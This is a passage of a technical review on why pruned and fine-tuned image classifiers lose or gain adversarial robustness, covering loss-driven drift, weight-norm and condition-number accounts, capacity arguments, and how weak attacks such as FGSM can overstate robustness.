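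Real images seem to allow more robustness at high clean accuracy. The fine-tuned network of Thorsteinsson and colleagues lost almost all its robustness while reaching 89% clean accuracy, but the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has higher clean accuracy and still classifies three-quarters of images correctly under attack. So 89% clean accuracy does not require giving up robustness, although a pruned ResNet-18 may be too small to match that model.

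### Drift or preference

This explanation has two versions. In the drift version, fine-tuning changes the weights, and robustness decays because nothing in the loss preserves it. In the preference version, the ordinary loss pushes the weights toward non-robust features because those features lower the loss.

In the toy model, training the sign-only classifier with logistic loss makes it start using the weak, fragile features at the first step. The loss penalizes probability placed on the wrong answer, which averages $0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$ for this classifier, so the gradient for each weak feature's weight is $-0.3 \times 0.095 \approx -0.03$. Because the gradient is negative, raising the weight lowers the loss. On attacked inputs, each weak feature's mean is $-0.3$, so the gradient becomes positive and training pushes any small positive weight back to zero.

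The push is stronger when more error remains. If the strong feature were right almost every time, the average wrong probability would be close to zero, and so would the gradient. Pruning usually raises a network's error sharply, so the push is strongest when fine-tuning begins.

Theory supports a preference for non-robust features in some settings. *Feature Averaging* (2024) constructs a case in which gradient descent, the standard training method, provably learns non-robust features although more robust ones exist. Ilyas and colleagues describe another in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier is available, yet any standard loss leads to a fragile one. In a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li, which *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) summarizes, clean training still produces robust features. Each unit learns one at full strength but also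 picks up small traces of many others, and an attacker can exploit these traces together.

The two versions of this explanation lead to different predictions. If robustness is lost only because the weights drift, it should fall further the more the weights move, whether or not clean accuracy improves, and a light constraint on fine-tuning should preserve it with little effect on clean accuracy. If training pushes the model toward non-robust features, robustness should fall as clean accuracy rises, and any constraint strong enough to preserve robustness should reduce clean accuracy.

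### Forgetting in transfer learning

Evidence that involves no pruning comes from transfer learning, in which engineers take a network trained on one task and retrain it for another. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, started from a robust CIFAR-100 network and fine-tuned it on unmodified CIFAR-10 images. To control how far the network could move, they added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

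$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda\,\big\| z_\theta(x) - z_0(x) \big\|_2 .$$

Here $z_\theta(x)$ is the output of the network's second-to-last layer, $z_0(x)$ is the output of the same layer in the original robust network, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
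| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| 0.1 | 73.39% | 18.62% |
| All layers frozen except the last | 72.05% | 17.70% |

With almost no penalty, the network lost nearly all of its robustness. Stronger penalties preserved it but lowered clean accuracy by up to 16 points. This trade-off may suggest that the ordinary loss favors less robust networks, although the penalty also stopped the network from adapting to its new task, which would lower clean accuracy either way.

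In *CARTL*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) took a robust network trained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned its last few blocks (groups of layers) on CIFAR-10, keeping the earlier layers fixed. Clean accuracy rose each time they retrained more blocks. Robust accuracy rose at first, as the network became better at the new task, then fell close to zero. Retraining the last four blocks gave 83.22% clean and 25.23% robust accuracy, retraining six gave 86.92% and 25.38%, and retraining eight gave 90.82% and 18.54%.

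A change to the method then recovered most of what the eight-block network had lost. Chen and colleagues divided the weights of each retrained layer by the layer's operator norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch an input change. This raised robust accuracy from 18.54% to 29.97% without any attacked images in the fine-tuning, and clean accuracy stayed at about 91%. A strict preference account predicts that clean accuracy would fall. At least part of the usual loss of robustness therefore does not improve clean accuracy, as the drift version predicts.

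An experiment by Chen and colleagues also bears on recalibration. They moved a robust CIFAR-10 network to SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and retrained only the last five blocks. Robust accuracy was 12.45% when the stored batch-normalization statistics in the earlier layers stayed fixed, and 4.71% when those statistics were updated on clean SVHN images. Updating them raised clean accuracy by about half a point. In the move from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, two datasets with much more similar images, the same choice changed robust accuracy by only half a point. A pruned network processes the same kind of images as before, so updating the statistics may do less harm there, but pruning itself also changes the statistics.

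*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off in vision transformers, a newer type of image network, fine-tuned on Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 classes. Under a weak attack, with a limit of 1/255, robust accuracy rose to about 25% by step 400 and then fell to about 10% as training converged, while clean accuracy reached about 90%. The models had no earlier adversarial training, so the robustness they lost was robustness that fine-tuning had just produced.

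In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) studied resistance to image corruptions such as blur and noise, which involve no attacker. They fine-tuned corruption-resistant networks on clean images from a harder dataset. The fine-tuned networks scored within about 1.4 points of networks that had never been trained to resist corruption.

### When the task stays the same

These results may not apply to pruning. A network that moves from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 has to learn new classes, and its old features may not suit them. Pruning leaves the images and classes the same, so fine-tuning afterward might change a robust network much less.

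In one experiment, Shafahi and colleagues kept the task the same. They took robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks with 17 blocks, reset the last few blocks to random values, and retrained those blocks on clean images from the original dataset. Robustness held when they reset only the final blocks, then dropped suddenly as they reset more. Robustness can therefore be lost without a change of task. But because the reset blocks started from random values, the experiment shows that clean training fails to rebuild robust features, not that it destroys existing ones.

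In *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) avoided that problem by fine-tuning robust networks from their existing weights. They trained one layer at a time on clean images from the original dataset. For each layer, they first estimated how much the adversarial loss could rise if the layer's weights changed by up to 10% of their overall size. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, tuning any of the layers they tried raised clean accuracy, but the network stayed robust only when they tuned the layer with the lowest estimate.

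That exception matters for the preference version. Moving the weights partway from their original values to the tuned ones raised both clean and robust accuracy, the latter by about 0.3 points. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim by Tsipras and colleagues that the best standard and robust classifiers rely on fundamentally different features. Some of what a model learns from clean training is compatible with robustness, and how much robustness it loses depends heavily on which weights the training changes.

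Shafahi and colleagues also report the strongest evidence for the objection. They fine-tuned their robust CIFAR-10 network on clean CIFAR-10 images with a penalty of only 0.00001, although a penalty a hundred times stronger had failed to preserve robustness in the transfer from CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy rose from 87.25% to 88.16%, and robust accuracy fell only from 45.84% to 45.31%. The ordinary loss may do little to change a robust network that already performs its task well, so a very light penalty may be enough to preserve robustness.

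Pruning changes that starting point because it leaves more error to correct. During fine-tuning, the pruned robust network of Thorsteinsson and colleagues gained 14 points of clean accuracy and lost 32 points of robust accuracy, while the unpruned network of Shafahi and colleagues gained less than one point of clean accuracy and lost about half a point of robust accuracy. This fits the toy model, in which the push toward fragile features grows with the remaining error. But the two experiments also differ in architecture, training schedule and penalty, so isolating the effect of pruning would require fine-tuning the same robust network with and without it. Even a large gap in that test could have another cause, because pruning itself may make the network amplify small input changes more.

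## Second explanation: the pruned network is more sensitive by its structure

Barsbey and colleagues' structural explanation covers compressible networks, which are easy to prune because most of their weight sits in a few filters or directions. It applies whatever loss the networks were trained on, even before they are pruned. It extends to a pruned and fine-tuned network only if fine-tuning strengthens the surviving parts.

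### How concentration amplifies an attack

A weight matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions. These factors are its singular values, and the largest is the operator norm when changes are measured by Euclidean length. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. It therefore measures a layer's total strength, regardless of how that strength is distributed across directions.

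Suppose one layer has singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) and another has (2, 0, 0, 0), so both have a Frobenius norm of 2. The first layer preserves the length of every input change, while the second doubles changes along one direction and erases changes along the other three. A random input change of length 1 has an average squared length of 1 after passing through either layer, so the second layer is no more sensitive to random noise. But an attacker can choose a change along the direction that the second layer doubles, which makes that layer more sensitive to attack.

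When the attack has a limit per pixel, the relevant operator norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, where a row holds the weights of one neuron. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one, which moves the neuron's output by the attack radius times that sum. Three layers with the same Frobenius norm show how much the arrangement matters:

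| Nonzero weights in a 4 × 4 layer | Largest stretch, Euclidean length | Largest stretch, per-pixel limit |
|---|---|---|
| A single 1 in each row, each in a different column | 1 | 1 |
| One row of (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 4 |
| One row of (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |

Concentrating the weight in one row quadruples the per-pixel stretch, but concentrating it further, in a single entry of that row, halves the stretch. Structured and unstructured sparsity can therefore have opposite effects on the same norm.

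### From one layer to the robustness gap

Barsbey and colleagues call a list of numbers $v$ compressible if a few large entries account for most of it. Let $v_k$ be the list with all but its $k$ largest entries set to zero. The share left over is then

$$r = \frac{\|v - v_k\|_1}{\|v\|_1},$$

the sum of the small entries divided by the sum of all entries, ignoring signs. A small $r$ with a small $k$ means high compressibility. A second number, the spread $\beta$, describes how unequal the large entries are: the $k$-th largest is $(1-\beta)$ times the largest. The lists (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1) both leave over 2/14 when $k = 2$, but the first has a spread of 0.8 and the second has none.

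The list can hold a layer's row sums, in which case compressibility means that whole filters are easy to prune. It can also hold the singular values, in which case a matrix of low rank, one with few nonzero singular values, approximates the layer well. For singular values in a layer of width $h$, they prove

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - h r^2}{k}}\;\|W\|_F \;\le\; \|W\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{1-r}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\;\|W\|_F ,$$

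where $\|W\|_2$ is the operator norm and $\|W\|_F$ the Frobenius norm. In words, if the total strength stays fixed and fewer singular values carry it, both limits on the largest stretch go up. For (1, 1, 1, 1), with $k = 4$ and nothing left over, both limits equal 1. For (2, 0, 0, 0), with $k = 1$, they are 2 and 4, and the true value is 2. The paper's main argument uses the upper limit, but the lower one matters more here. A higher upper limit merely allows a larger stretch, whereas a higher lower limit forces one.

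The matching upper limit for rows is

$$\|W\|_\infty \le \frac{1-r}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h k_r} + h r_r}{k}\;\|W\|_F .$$

Here $k$ counts the dominant rows, $k_r$ counts the dominant weights within each row, and $r_r$ is the share left over within a row, computed from squared weights. As in the table, the limit rises with fewer dominant rows and falls with fewer dominant weights per row. Barsbey and colleagues tested this prediction by adding a penalty on individual weights. The penalty offset some of the harm from row concentration under per-pixel attacks, but not the harm from concentrated singular values under Euclidean attacks.

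The largest factor by which a whole network can stretch an input change is its Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the layers' operator norms gives an upper limit, usually a very pessimistic one, because it assumes that each layer's output points exactly along the next layer's most sensitive direction. Two layers with singular values (2, 0, 0, 0) stretch a change fourfold if their strong directions line up, and erase it if they are perpendicular. The paper therefore multiplies the product by alignment terms of at most 1. Call the resulting limit $\Lambda$. For two classes and the logistic loss,

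$$L_\varepsilon(\theta) - L(\theta) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\Lambda\,\|C\| ,$$

where $L$ and $L_\varepsilon$ are now averages over all possible images and $C$ holds the weights of the final classifying layer. The adversarial loss can exceed the ordinary loss by at most the attack radius, times the stretch, times the size of those final weights. Small operator norms therefore keep the gap small.

### Pruning alone does not raise the norm

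Dropping the small singular values from (2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) leaves (2, 0, 0, 0), so the largest stretch is still 2. Deleting filters removes rows, and the largest remaining row sum cannot exceed the old maximum. By these measures, pruning does not make the network more sensitive, and the pruned network keeps a vulnerability that the compressible network already had.

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* extends the point to single weights. Its proof bounds each layer's stretch by the smaller of the Frobenius norm and the geometric mean of the largest row and column sums. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase either, so pruning never weakens the guarantee.

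Pruning can still increase the true stretch. For example, a layer with rows (1, 1) and (1, −0.9) has a largest singular value of about 1.43. Magnitude pruning removes the −0.9, which raises the largest singular value to about 1.62 because the removed weight partly cancelled the others. The limit used in the proof nevertheless falls from 1.95 to 1.73. The theorem is about what one can guarantee, and the paper acknowledges that its limit can be loose.

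Pruning can also make an attack stronger relative to the image. Suppose a layer has singular values (2, 1, 1, 1), and an image of length 1 has equal components in all four directions. The layer's output for this image has length 1.32. Pruning the three weaker directions reduces that length to 1, but the layer still doubles a change along the strong direction. If recalibration then scales the image's output back up to 1.32, the layer multiplies that change by about 2.6 instead of 2.

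Relearning can do the same on a larger scale. A pruned network has fewer parts with which to separate the classes, and strengthening those parts is one way to lower the ordinary loss. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* notes that training steps may enlarge the norms. So the structural explanation adds to the one based on the loss.

The clearest measurements of such growth come from low-rank training, which limits each layer to a fixed or adaptive number of nonzero singular values throughout training. Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023), in *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, argue that the singular values of such layers grow to make up for the missing parameters. Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, compared the same layer in a full and a low-rank VGG-16.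 Its largest singular value was 1.86 in the full network and 2.78 in the low-rank one, though they caution that the difference may be smaller in other layers and architectures. Under a one-step attack, the full network kept 54.96% accuracy and the low-rank one 43.39%. Neither study pruned a finished network and then fine-tuned it, so we can only infer from these results that singular values also grow during fine-tuning.

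### Concentrated networks under attack

Barsbey and colleagues first checked whether attacks use the strong directions. They trained small networks with one hidden layer, with and without a penalty that concentrates the singular values. Attacks on the network trained without the penalty used all 20 of its strongest directions, while attacks on the penalized network used only a few. On one image, PGD converged on the strongest direction by its sixth step. An attack using only the network's outputs also converged on it, after about 200 steps.

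They then compared the predicted limit on the gap between adversarial and ordinary loss with the measured gap. They used networks with two hidden layers of 300 units, trained to classify handwritten digits as 0–4 or 5–9, and varied the rank of the layers. The correlation was 0.947, but the limit was about ten times too high, so it ranks these networks well without predicting their actual losses. A strong correlation is also easier to get when the networks differ mainly in rank, because anything else that changes with rank would also track the gap. The product of the layers' norms rose as the singular values became more concentrated, as the theory requires, but alignment between layers showed no steady pattern.

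Results for larger networks were broadly similar. The most useful figures come from two transformers pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on clean images with a penalty that shrinks whole rows. The attack limit was 2/255.

| Penalty strength | ViT on CIFAR-10, clean / robust | Swin on SVHN, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% / 38.3% | 88.9% / 38.4% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% / 21.9% | 88.0% / 32.6% |
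| 0.05 | 87.3% / 12.3% | 88.1% / 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% / 11.1% | 87.5% / 8.3% |

The Swin network lost 30 points of robust accuracy but only 1.4 points of clean accuracy. Every result in the table comes from training on clean images with the ordinary loss, so the lack of attacked images can't explain the differences between rows. The penalty might have changed which features the network learned as well as how strongly it used them, and the accuracies alone can't separate these effects.

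For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the paper reports results only as curves. Robust accuracy fell as compressibility rose, although under row concentration it first increased slightly. In adversarial training, half of each batch consisted of attacked images and the attack limit was the usual 8/255. This raised robustness overall, but the more compressible networks were still less robust than the others. That result is harder to explain by the loss alone than any result from the experiments on clean data, because here the loss included attacks.

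Another experiment separates the effect of concentrating the weights from the effect of making them larger. A universal adversarial example is a single change that fools a network on many different images. Scaling up all the weights made fully connected networks easier to attack one image at a time, but not with universal changes. Concentrating the weights made both kinds of attack easier, which fits the idea that the network has a few sensitive directions shared by all images.

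### After pruning and fine-tuning

A compressible network still has an advantage when pruning is necessary. Barsbey and colleagues pruned filters from two adversarially trained ResNet-18s, one trained to be compressible and one not. The ordinary network started out more accurate and more robust, but lost accuracy and robustness faster as pruning increased. At high sparsity the compressible network did considerably better, though it never matched the unpruned ordinary network.

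In an appendix, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 was pruned by removing filters at the same rate in every layer, then fine-tuned on clean CIFAR-10 images until convergence. As sparsity increased, robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy, and fine-tuning widened the gap. The paper plots these results but doesn't state the values. It treats fine-tuning as a separate source of vulnerability and attributes the effect to an imbalance in norms.

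The result supports the idea that fine-tuning does harm, but it doesn't identify the cause, because the loss explanation predicts the same curves. The appendix reports no operator norms for these networks, so readers can't tell whether the surviving filters grew, or whether the networks with the most growth lost the most robustness. Recording each layer's norm before pruning, after pruning and after fine-tuning would show whether the filters grew, with little extra computation.

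The same appendix reports a repeat of the test with adversarial fine-tuning, which shows the same pattern. Because adversarial fine-tuning trains on attacked images, this result is stronger evidence for a structural cause than the result from clean fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning used equal shares of attacked and clean images, and other studies find that adversarial fine-tuning restores most of the lost robustness. A shortage of capacity could also produce these curves.

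The team did measure norms in pruned networks elsewhere. Two pruning methods designed for robustness produced networks with smaller per-pixel operator norms than their baselines. One of them, grouped kernel pruning, uses no adversarial training, so training on attacked images can't be the cause of its smaller norms. However, the measurement compares pruning methods and doesn't show how norms change during fine-tuning.

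Independent evidence suggests that smaller norms help robustness. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) includes two simple networks with about 45% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. As attacks grew stronger, the network with a Lipschitz limit of 15.2 lost accuracy more gradually than the one with a limit of 7,618.8. Chen and colleagues also recovered robustness in transfer learning by dividing each retrained layer by its operator norm.

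Batch normalization complicates such measurements. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), capping the norm of a convolutional layer in a ResNet-18 raised the norm of the batch-normalization layer after it. Together, the two layers stretched inputs only somewhat less than before, and robustness improved only slightly. A test on pruned networks would therefore have to measure each convolutional layer together with the batch-normalization layer that follows it.

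### Ill-conditioned layers

Two other groups explain the fragility of compressed networks through the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of a layer's largest singular value to its smallest. For an input $x$, an input change $\delta x$, and the resulting output $y$ and output change $\delta y$,

$$\frac{\|\delta y\|}{\|y\|} \;\le\; \kappa(W)\,\frac{\|\delta x\|}{\|x\|} .$$

The relative change in the output is at most $\kappa$ times the relative change in the input. It reaches this bound when the image lies along the weakest direction and the attack lies along the strongest.

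Savostianova and colleagues calculate a low-rank layer's condition number from only its nonzero singular values. They found that condition numbers grew moderately during training in a full network but sharply in low-rank ones, so they devised a training method that caps the condition numbers. The table gives their results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 under FGSM with a perturbation limit of 0.006, or about 1.5/255.

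| Network | Parameters removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 90.87% | 46.40% |
| Full size, $\kappa = 1$ in every layer | 0% | 89.65% | 45.08% |
| Plain low-rank | 50% | 89.95% | 38.56% |
| Low-rank, $\kappa \le 1.1$ | 50% | 91.17% | 52.12% |
| Low-rank, $\kappa = 1$ | 50% | 91.31% | 41.57% |
| Plain low-rank | 80% | 88.06% | 32.34% |
| Low-rank, $\kappa \le 1.1$ | 80% | 90.63% | 37.60% |
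| Low-rank, $\kappa = 1$ | 80% | 90.54% | 42.37% |

Capping the condition number improved robustness at both levels of compression, and at 50% the best compressed network was more robust than the full-size one. So a small number of directions does not by itself make a network fragile. But the condition number is a poor predictor of robustness on its own. The full-size network with perfect conditioning was slightly less robust than the ordinary one, and at 50% compression perfect conditioning did ten points worse than near-perfect conditioning. These results also come from FGSM, a weak attack, and stronger attacks might change the ranking.

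Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, apply the idea to unstructured pruning. They argue that moderate sparsity helps by lowering the Lipschitz constant, while extreme sparsity leaves entire rows or columns empty and makes the condition number explode. Their central inequality is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\Lambda_x}{\|W\|} \le \kappa(W),$$

where $\Lambda_x$ is the Lipschitz constant near a given image. They reason that as sparsity shrinks $\|W\|$, the left side grows and pushes $\kappa$ up. That follows only if $\Lambda_x$ stops falling before $\|W\|$ does, which they argue for but do not prove.

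Their definition also counts zero singular values, so the layer with singular values (2, 0, 0, 0) has an infinite condition number. Under the definition of Savostianova and colleagues, its condition number is 1, the best possible. The infinite value is a problem because deleting an all-zero row can make the condition number finite, even though the layer's other outputs stay the same.

Feng and colleagues adversarially trained sparse WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10, with and without a penalty meant to control the condition number. Under AutoAttack, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 49.92% to 54.09% at 90% sparsity, and from 45.61% to 53.54% at 95%. The penalty is the sum over layers of $\log(\tau + \|W\|_F^2)$, with $\tau$ a small constant. It acts directly on the overall size of the weights, but shrinking a whole layer evenly doesn't change its condition number. The gain may therefore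 come from smaller norms, which would fit the account of Barsbey and colleagues at least as well.

### Does a robust network need more capacity?

A pruned network might also be too small to be robust. Mądry and colleagues reason that a robust classifier must keep its decision boundary away from every training image, which takes a more complicated boundary than just separating the images. In their experiments, small networks gained robustness only by losing clean accuracy.

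Theory supports this for some tasks. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs problems in which a simple classifier is accurate, even under random noise, but no simple classifier resists attack. Robust classifiers exist for these problems, but they must be more complex, in some cases exponentially so. In the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, no classifier of any size can avoid the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) proves that fitting a training set robustly requires a model class with more capacity than ordinary fitting does.

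The number of extra parameters needed for robustness depends on the size of the attack. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) consider the ratio of the attack radius to the distance between differently labelled training points. When this ratio is small, memorizing the data robustly takes about as many parameters as memorizing it without robustness. As the ratio rises, more parameters are needed. These results concern the training data, and a network that fits that data robustly may still fail on new images.

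Capacity cannot explain the loss of robustness that Thorsteinsson and colleagues measured during standard fine-tuning. Their pruned robust network was the same size before and after fine-tuning, so a network of that size can be much more robust than theirs was after fine-tuning. Capacity could still limit how much clean and robust accuracy a pruned network can have at once, even with the best possible fine-tuning.

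Extra capacity also does little for robustness without adversarial training. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) tested versions of the image network Inception v3 with between half and twice the usual number of filters. It measured robustness as accuracy on attacked images divided by accuracy on clean ones. With adversarial training, larger versions were more robust, with some exceptions under many-step attacks. With ordinary training, robustness peaked at a certain size and then declined. Restoring a pruned network's missing filters and fine-tuning it on clean images would therefore probably not make it robust.

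## The opposing view: pruning and standard fine-tuning can improve robustness

Some researchers argue that a large network is easy to fool because it has more capacity than its task requires. On this view, pruning filters or layers removes the excess and so acts as regularization, meaning that it keeps the network from fitting its training data too closely. A pruned network fine-tuned on clean images should then be harder to fool than the original.

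Jordao and Pedrini (2021) argue for this view in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*. They cite earlier findings that a network resists attack better when its computation stops at an early layer, which in effect makes it shallower, and that strongly regularized networks are less vulnerable. Other researchers had already found that pruning can reduce overfitting. If it also reduced vulnerability, engineers would gain some protection without needing adversarial training.

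Such an effect is possible in the toy model of strong and weak features, where the classifier fitted to clean data became more robust when it had fewer weak features to use. A real network would benefit in the same way only if fine-tuning the remaining weights did not restore its reliance on fragile patterns.

### Gains from pruning filters and layers

Jordao and Pedrini scored each filter or layer in standard models by how closely its output relates to the class labels, removed the lowest-scoring ones in a single round, and fine-tuned the pruned models on clean CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs. They tested these models with FGSM at 8/255, with a blank square over the middle of each image, and with changes such as blur and contrast. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed relative to the unpruned models.

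| Network | Removed | FGSM | Blank square | Blur, contrast etc. | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | Filters | +3.68 | +2.76 | +1.58 | +0.60 |
| ResNet56 | Layers | +3.20 | +1.06 | +1.05 | +0.84 |
| ResNet56 | Both | +0.36 | +4.62 | −4.13 | −0.60 |
| MobileNetV2 | Filters | +0.64 | +3.35 | −0.60 | +0.37 |
| MobileNetV2 | Layers | +1.44 | +2.12 | −0.49 | +0.15 |
| VGG16 | Filters | −2.21 | +4.86 | −1.00 | +0.89 |

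In the best-known result (first row), ResNet56's accuracy under FGSM rose from 21.60% to 25.28%. It rose by between 3.00 and 4.29 points with each of five scoring methods. But VGG16 lost 2.21 points under the same attack. Jordao and Pedrini suggest that deeper networks benefit more because they have more excess capacity. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because MobileNetV2 has 51 layers, almost as many as ResNet56, and gained less than a point from filter pruning.

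They also compared fine-tuning with training from scratch. Two networks with the pruned ResNet56's shape, trained from random weights for different numbers of epochs, gained 3.64 and 1.64 points under FGSM, compared with 3.68 for fine-tuning. A third, which started from the unpruned network's weights from early in training, gained 1.40. Fine-tuning had a clear advantage only on images with a blank square, where the other three networks all did worse than the unpruned one.

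The 3.64-point gain supports the capacity argument, since a small network can apparently do as well under FGSM without inheriting weights from a larger one. But the two networks that started from random weights ended up two points apart despite having the same architecture, so training length and chance can produce differences more than half as large as that gain. Jordao and Pedrini also don't report results for an unpruned network trained for 200 more epochs, so the extra training may explain part of the gain.

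They also removed one filter at a time without any fine-tuning. In about 80% of cases, accuracy under FGSM rose and clean accuracy fell by no more than one point. Capacity can't easily explain these gains, because removing a single filter barely changes it. FGSM accuracy may simply be sensitive to small disturbances of the weights.

### Moderate sparsity

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, make a more limited claim: moderate sparsity helps and extreme sparsity hurts. Their theory starts from a known guarantee. Let $g_{\hat y}(x)$ be the network's output for the class it predicts and $g_k(x)$ its output for another class. Within a fixed region around the image, a change $\delta$ cannot alter the prediction if

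$$\|\delta\| \;\le\; \min_{k \ne \hat y}\; \frac{g_{\hat y}(x) - g_k(x)}{L_k},$$

where $L_k$ is the local Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the difference between the two outputs can change in that region. Guo and colleagues prove that when weights disappear at random, an upper limit on the average $L_k$ falls as sparsity rises. If the predicted class keeps the same lead over the others, a smaller $L_k$ means that an attacker needs a larger change.

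The proof does not rule out the opposite outcome. Magnitude pruning does not remove weights at random, and pruning may shrink the lead as well as $L_k$. The upper limit also grows with the size of the surviving weights, which retraining can increase.

Guo and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest weights and retrained on clean images, using small networks for handwritten digits and larger ones for CIFAR-10. They tested robustness with FGSM, a version of FGSM with a random start, DeepFool, and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The last two search for the smallest Euclidean change that fools the network. DeepFool does this by repeatedly treating the network as linear near the current image, while the Carlini–Wagner attack solves an optimization problem. Robustness rose at moderate sparsity and dropped sharply at higher sparsity, in some cases before clean accuracy did.

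Whether pruning appears to improve robustness can depend on the attack used to test it. In earlier work, a digit network pruned to 98% sparsity had 38.2% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 26.6% for the unpruned version, which suggests that pruning made it more robust. But DeepFool needed a smaller average change to make the pruned network misclassify an input (1.11 instead of 1.39), which suggests the opposite. Both results can be correct because the two attacks measure the size of a change differently, but testing with FGSM alone would have missed the loss of robustness under DeepFool. A second digit network from earlier work, pruned to 99% sparsity, got worse on both measures.

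NIPS reviewers raised similar concerns about *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018). One doubted that the paper's two measures of robustness were general and asked why other work from the same year had reached opposite conclusions. Another wanted larger attack limits and more kinds of attack. Pavlitska and colleagues describe one of the conflicting studies, an unpublished paper by Wang and others, in which pruned standard models did worse than the originals under FGSM. Researchers therefore disagreed about whether pruning helps or hurts robustness, even under the same one-step attack.

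### How a weak attack can make a network look robust

For a linear classifier, FGSM is the strongest possible attack with a per-pixel limit, because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, partly because units switch on or off. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) found that an FGSM attack at 8/255 switched about 8% of the units in a small CIFAR-10 network. PGD can adjust to such changes because it takes several steps, whereas FGSM takes only one.

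The scale of a network's outputs is a less obvious source of error. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by $m$. The usual loss and its gradient are

$$\ell = \ln\!\left(1 + e^{-m}\right), \qquad \nabla_x \ell = -\,q\,\nabla_x m, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}},$$

where $q$ is the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. Now multiply all the outputs by 3. Every image keeps its label, so the network is exactly as robust as before. The gradient shrinks but keeps its direction, and since FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, the attack should work just as well.

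Rounding can distort or erase the gradient an attacker follows. The gradient has one term that raises the wrong class's output, weighted by that class's probability $q$, and another that lowers the correct class's output, weighted by 1 minus the correct class's probability. In 32-bit arithmetic, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its output leads the wrong class's by more than about 17. The second term then disappears, which distorts the attack's direction. At a lead of around 100, $q$ also rounds to zero, and no gradient is left. Tripling the outputs can therefore disrupt an attack that worked before, because it turns a lead of 6, which causes no rounding problem, into a lead of 18.

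Lee and Chandrakasan's measurements fit this calculation. In one of their networks, the average lead was 7.2 on images where FGSM succeeded and 18.7 on images where it failed. They fix this by aiming the attack at the second most likely class, which makes the loss large enough to give a usable gradient. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trace the error to the same gap between the two largest outputs and correct it by rescaling the outputs. They warn that PGD with the usual loss also often overstates robustness. AutoAttack is less affected because one of its loss functions is a ratio of two differences between outputs, so the scale cancels out.

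Output scale depends on how a network was trained. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, keeps the outputs smaller. Lee and Chandrakasan trained the same WideResNet, a wide image network, in several ways on CIFAR-10 and attacked it at 4/255 with and without their corrections:

| Training | FGSM | FGSM, corrected | PGD | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 21.90% | 5.94% | 0.02% | 0% |
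| Weight decay | 31.47% | 20.31% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Increasingly strong weight decay | 47.83% | 36.46% | 1.85% | 0.63% |
| Adversarial training | 67.62% | 66.46% | 65.58% | 64.82% |

Under FGSM, weight decay seems to add about 10 points of robustness, and correcting for output scale does not remove the advantage. But PGD defeats the networks almost completely, with or without weight decay. The adversarially trained network's accuracy hardly changes from one column to the next, as a truly robust network's should.

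The number of attack steps also affects measured robustness. Under a five-step PGD attack with a Euclidean limit on the perturbation, the network trained with increasingly strong weight decay kept 7.11% accuracy, compared with 0.12% for the unregularized network. With 100 steps, the accuracy of the network with weight decay fell below 0.1%.

### Pruning results before and after correction

Lee and Chandrakasan also applied their corrections to pruning. They removed a quarter of a WideResNet's remaining convolutional weights in each of nine rounds, until 7.5% were left, and fine-tuned on clean images for ten epochs after each round. They ran this procedure once with weight decay and once without, then tested both networks against nine-step PGD with perturbations bounded in Euclidean norm.

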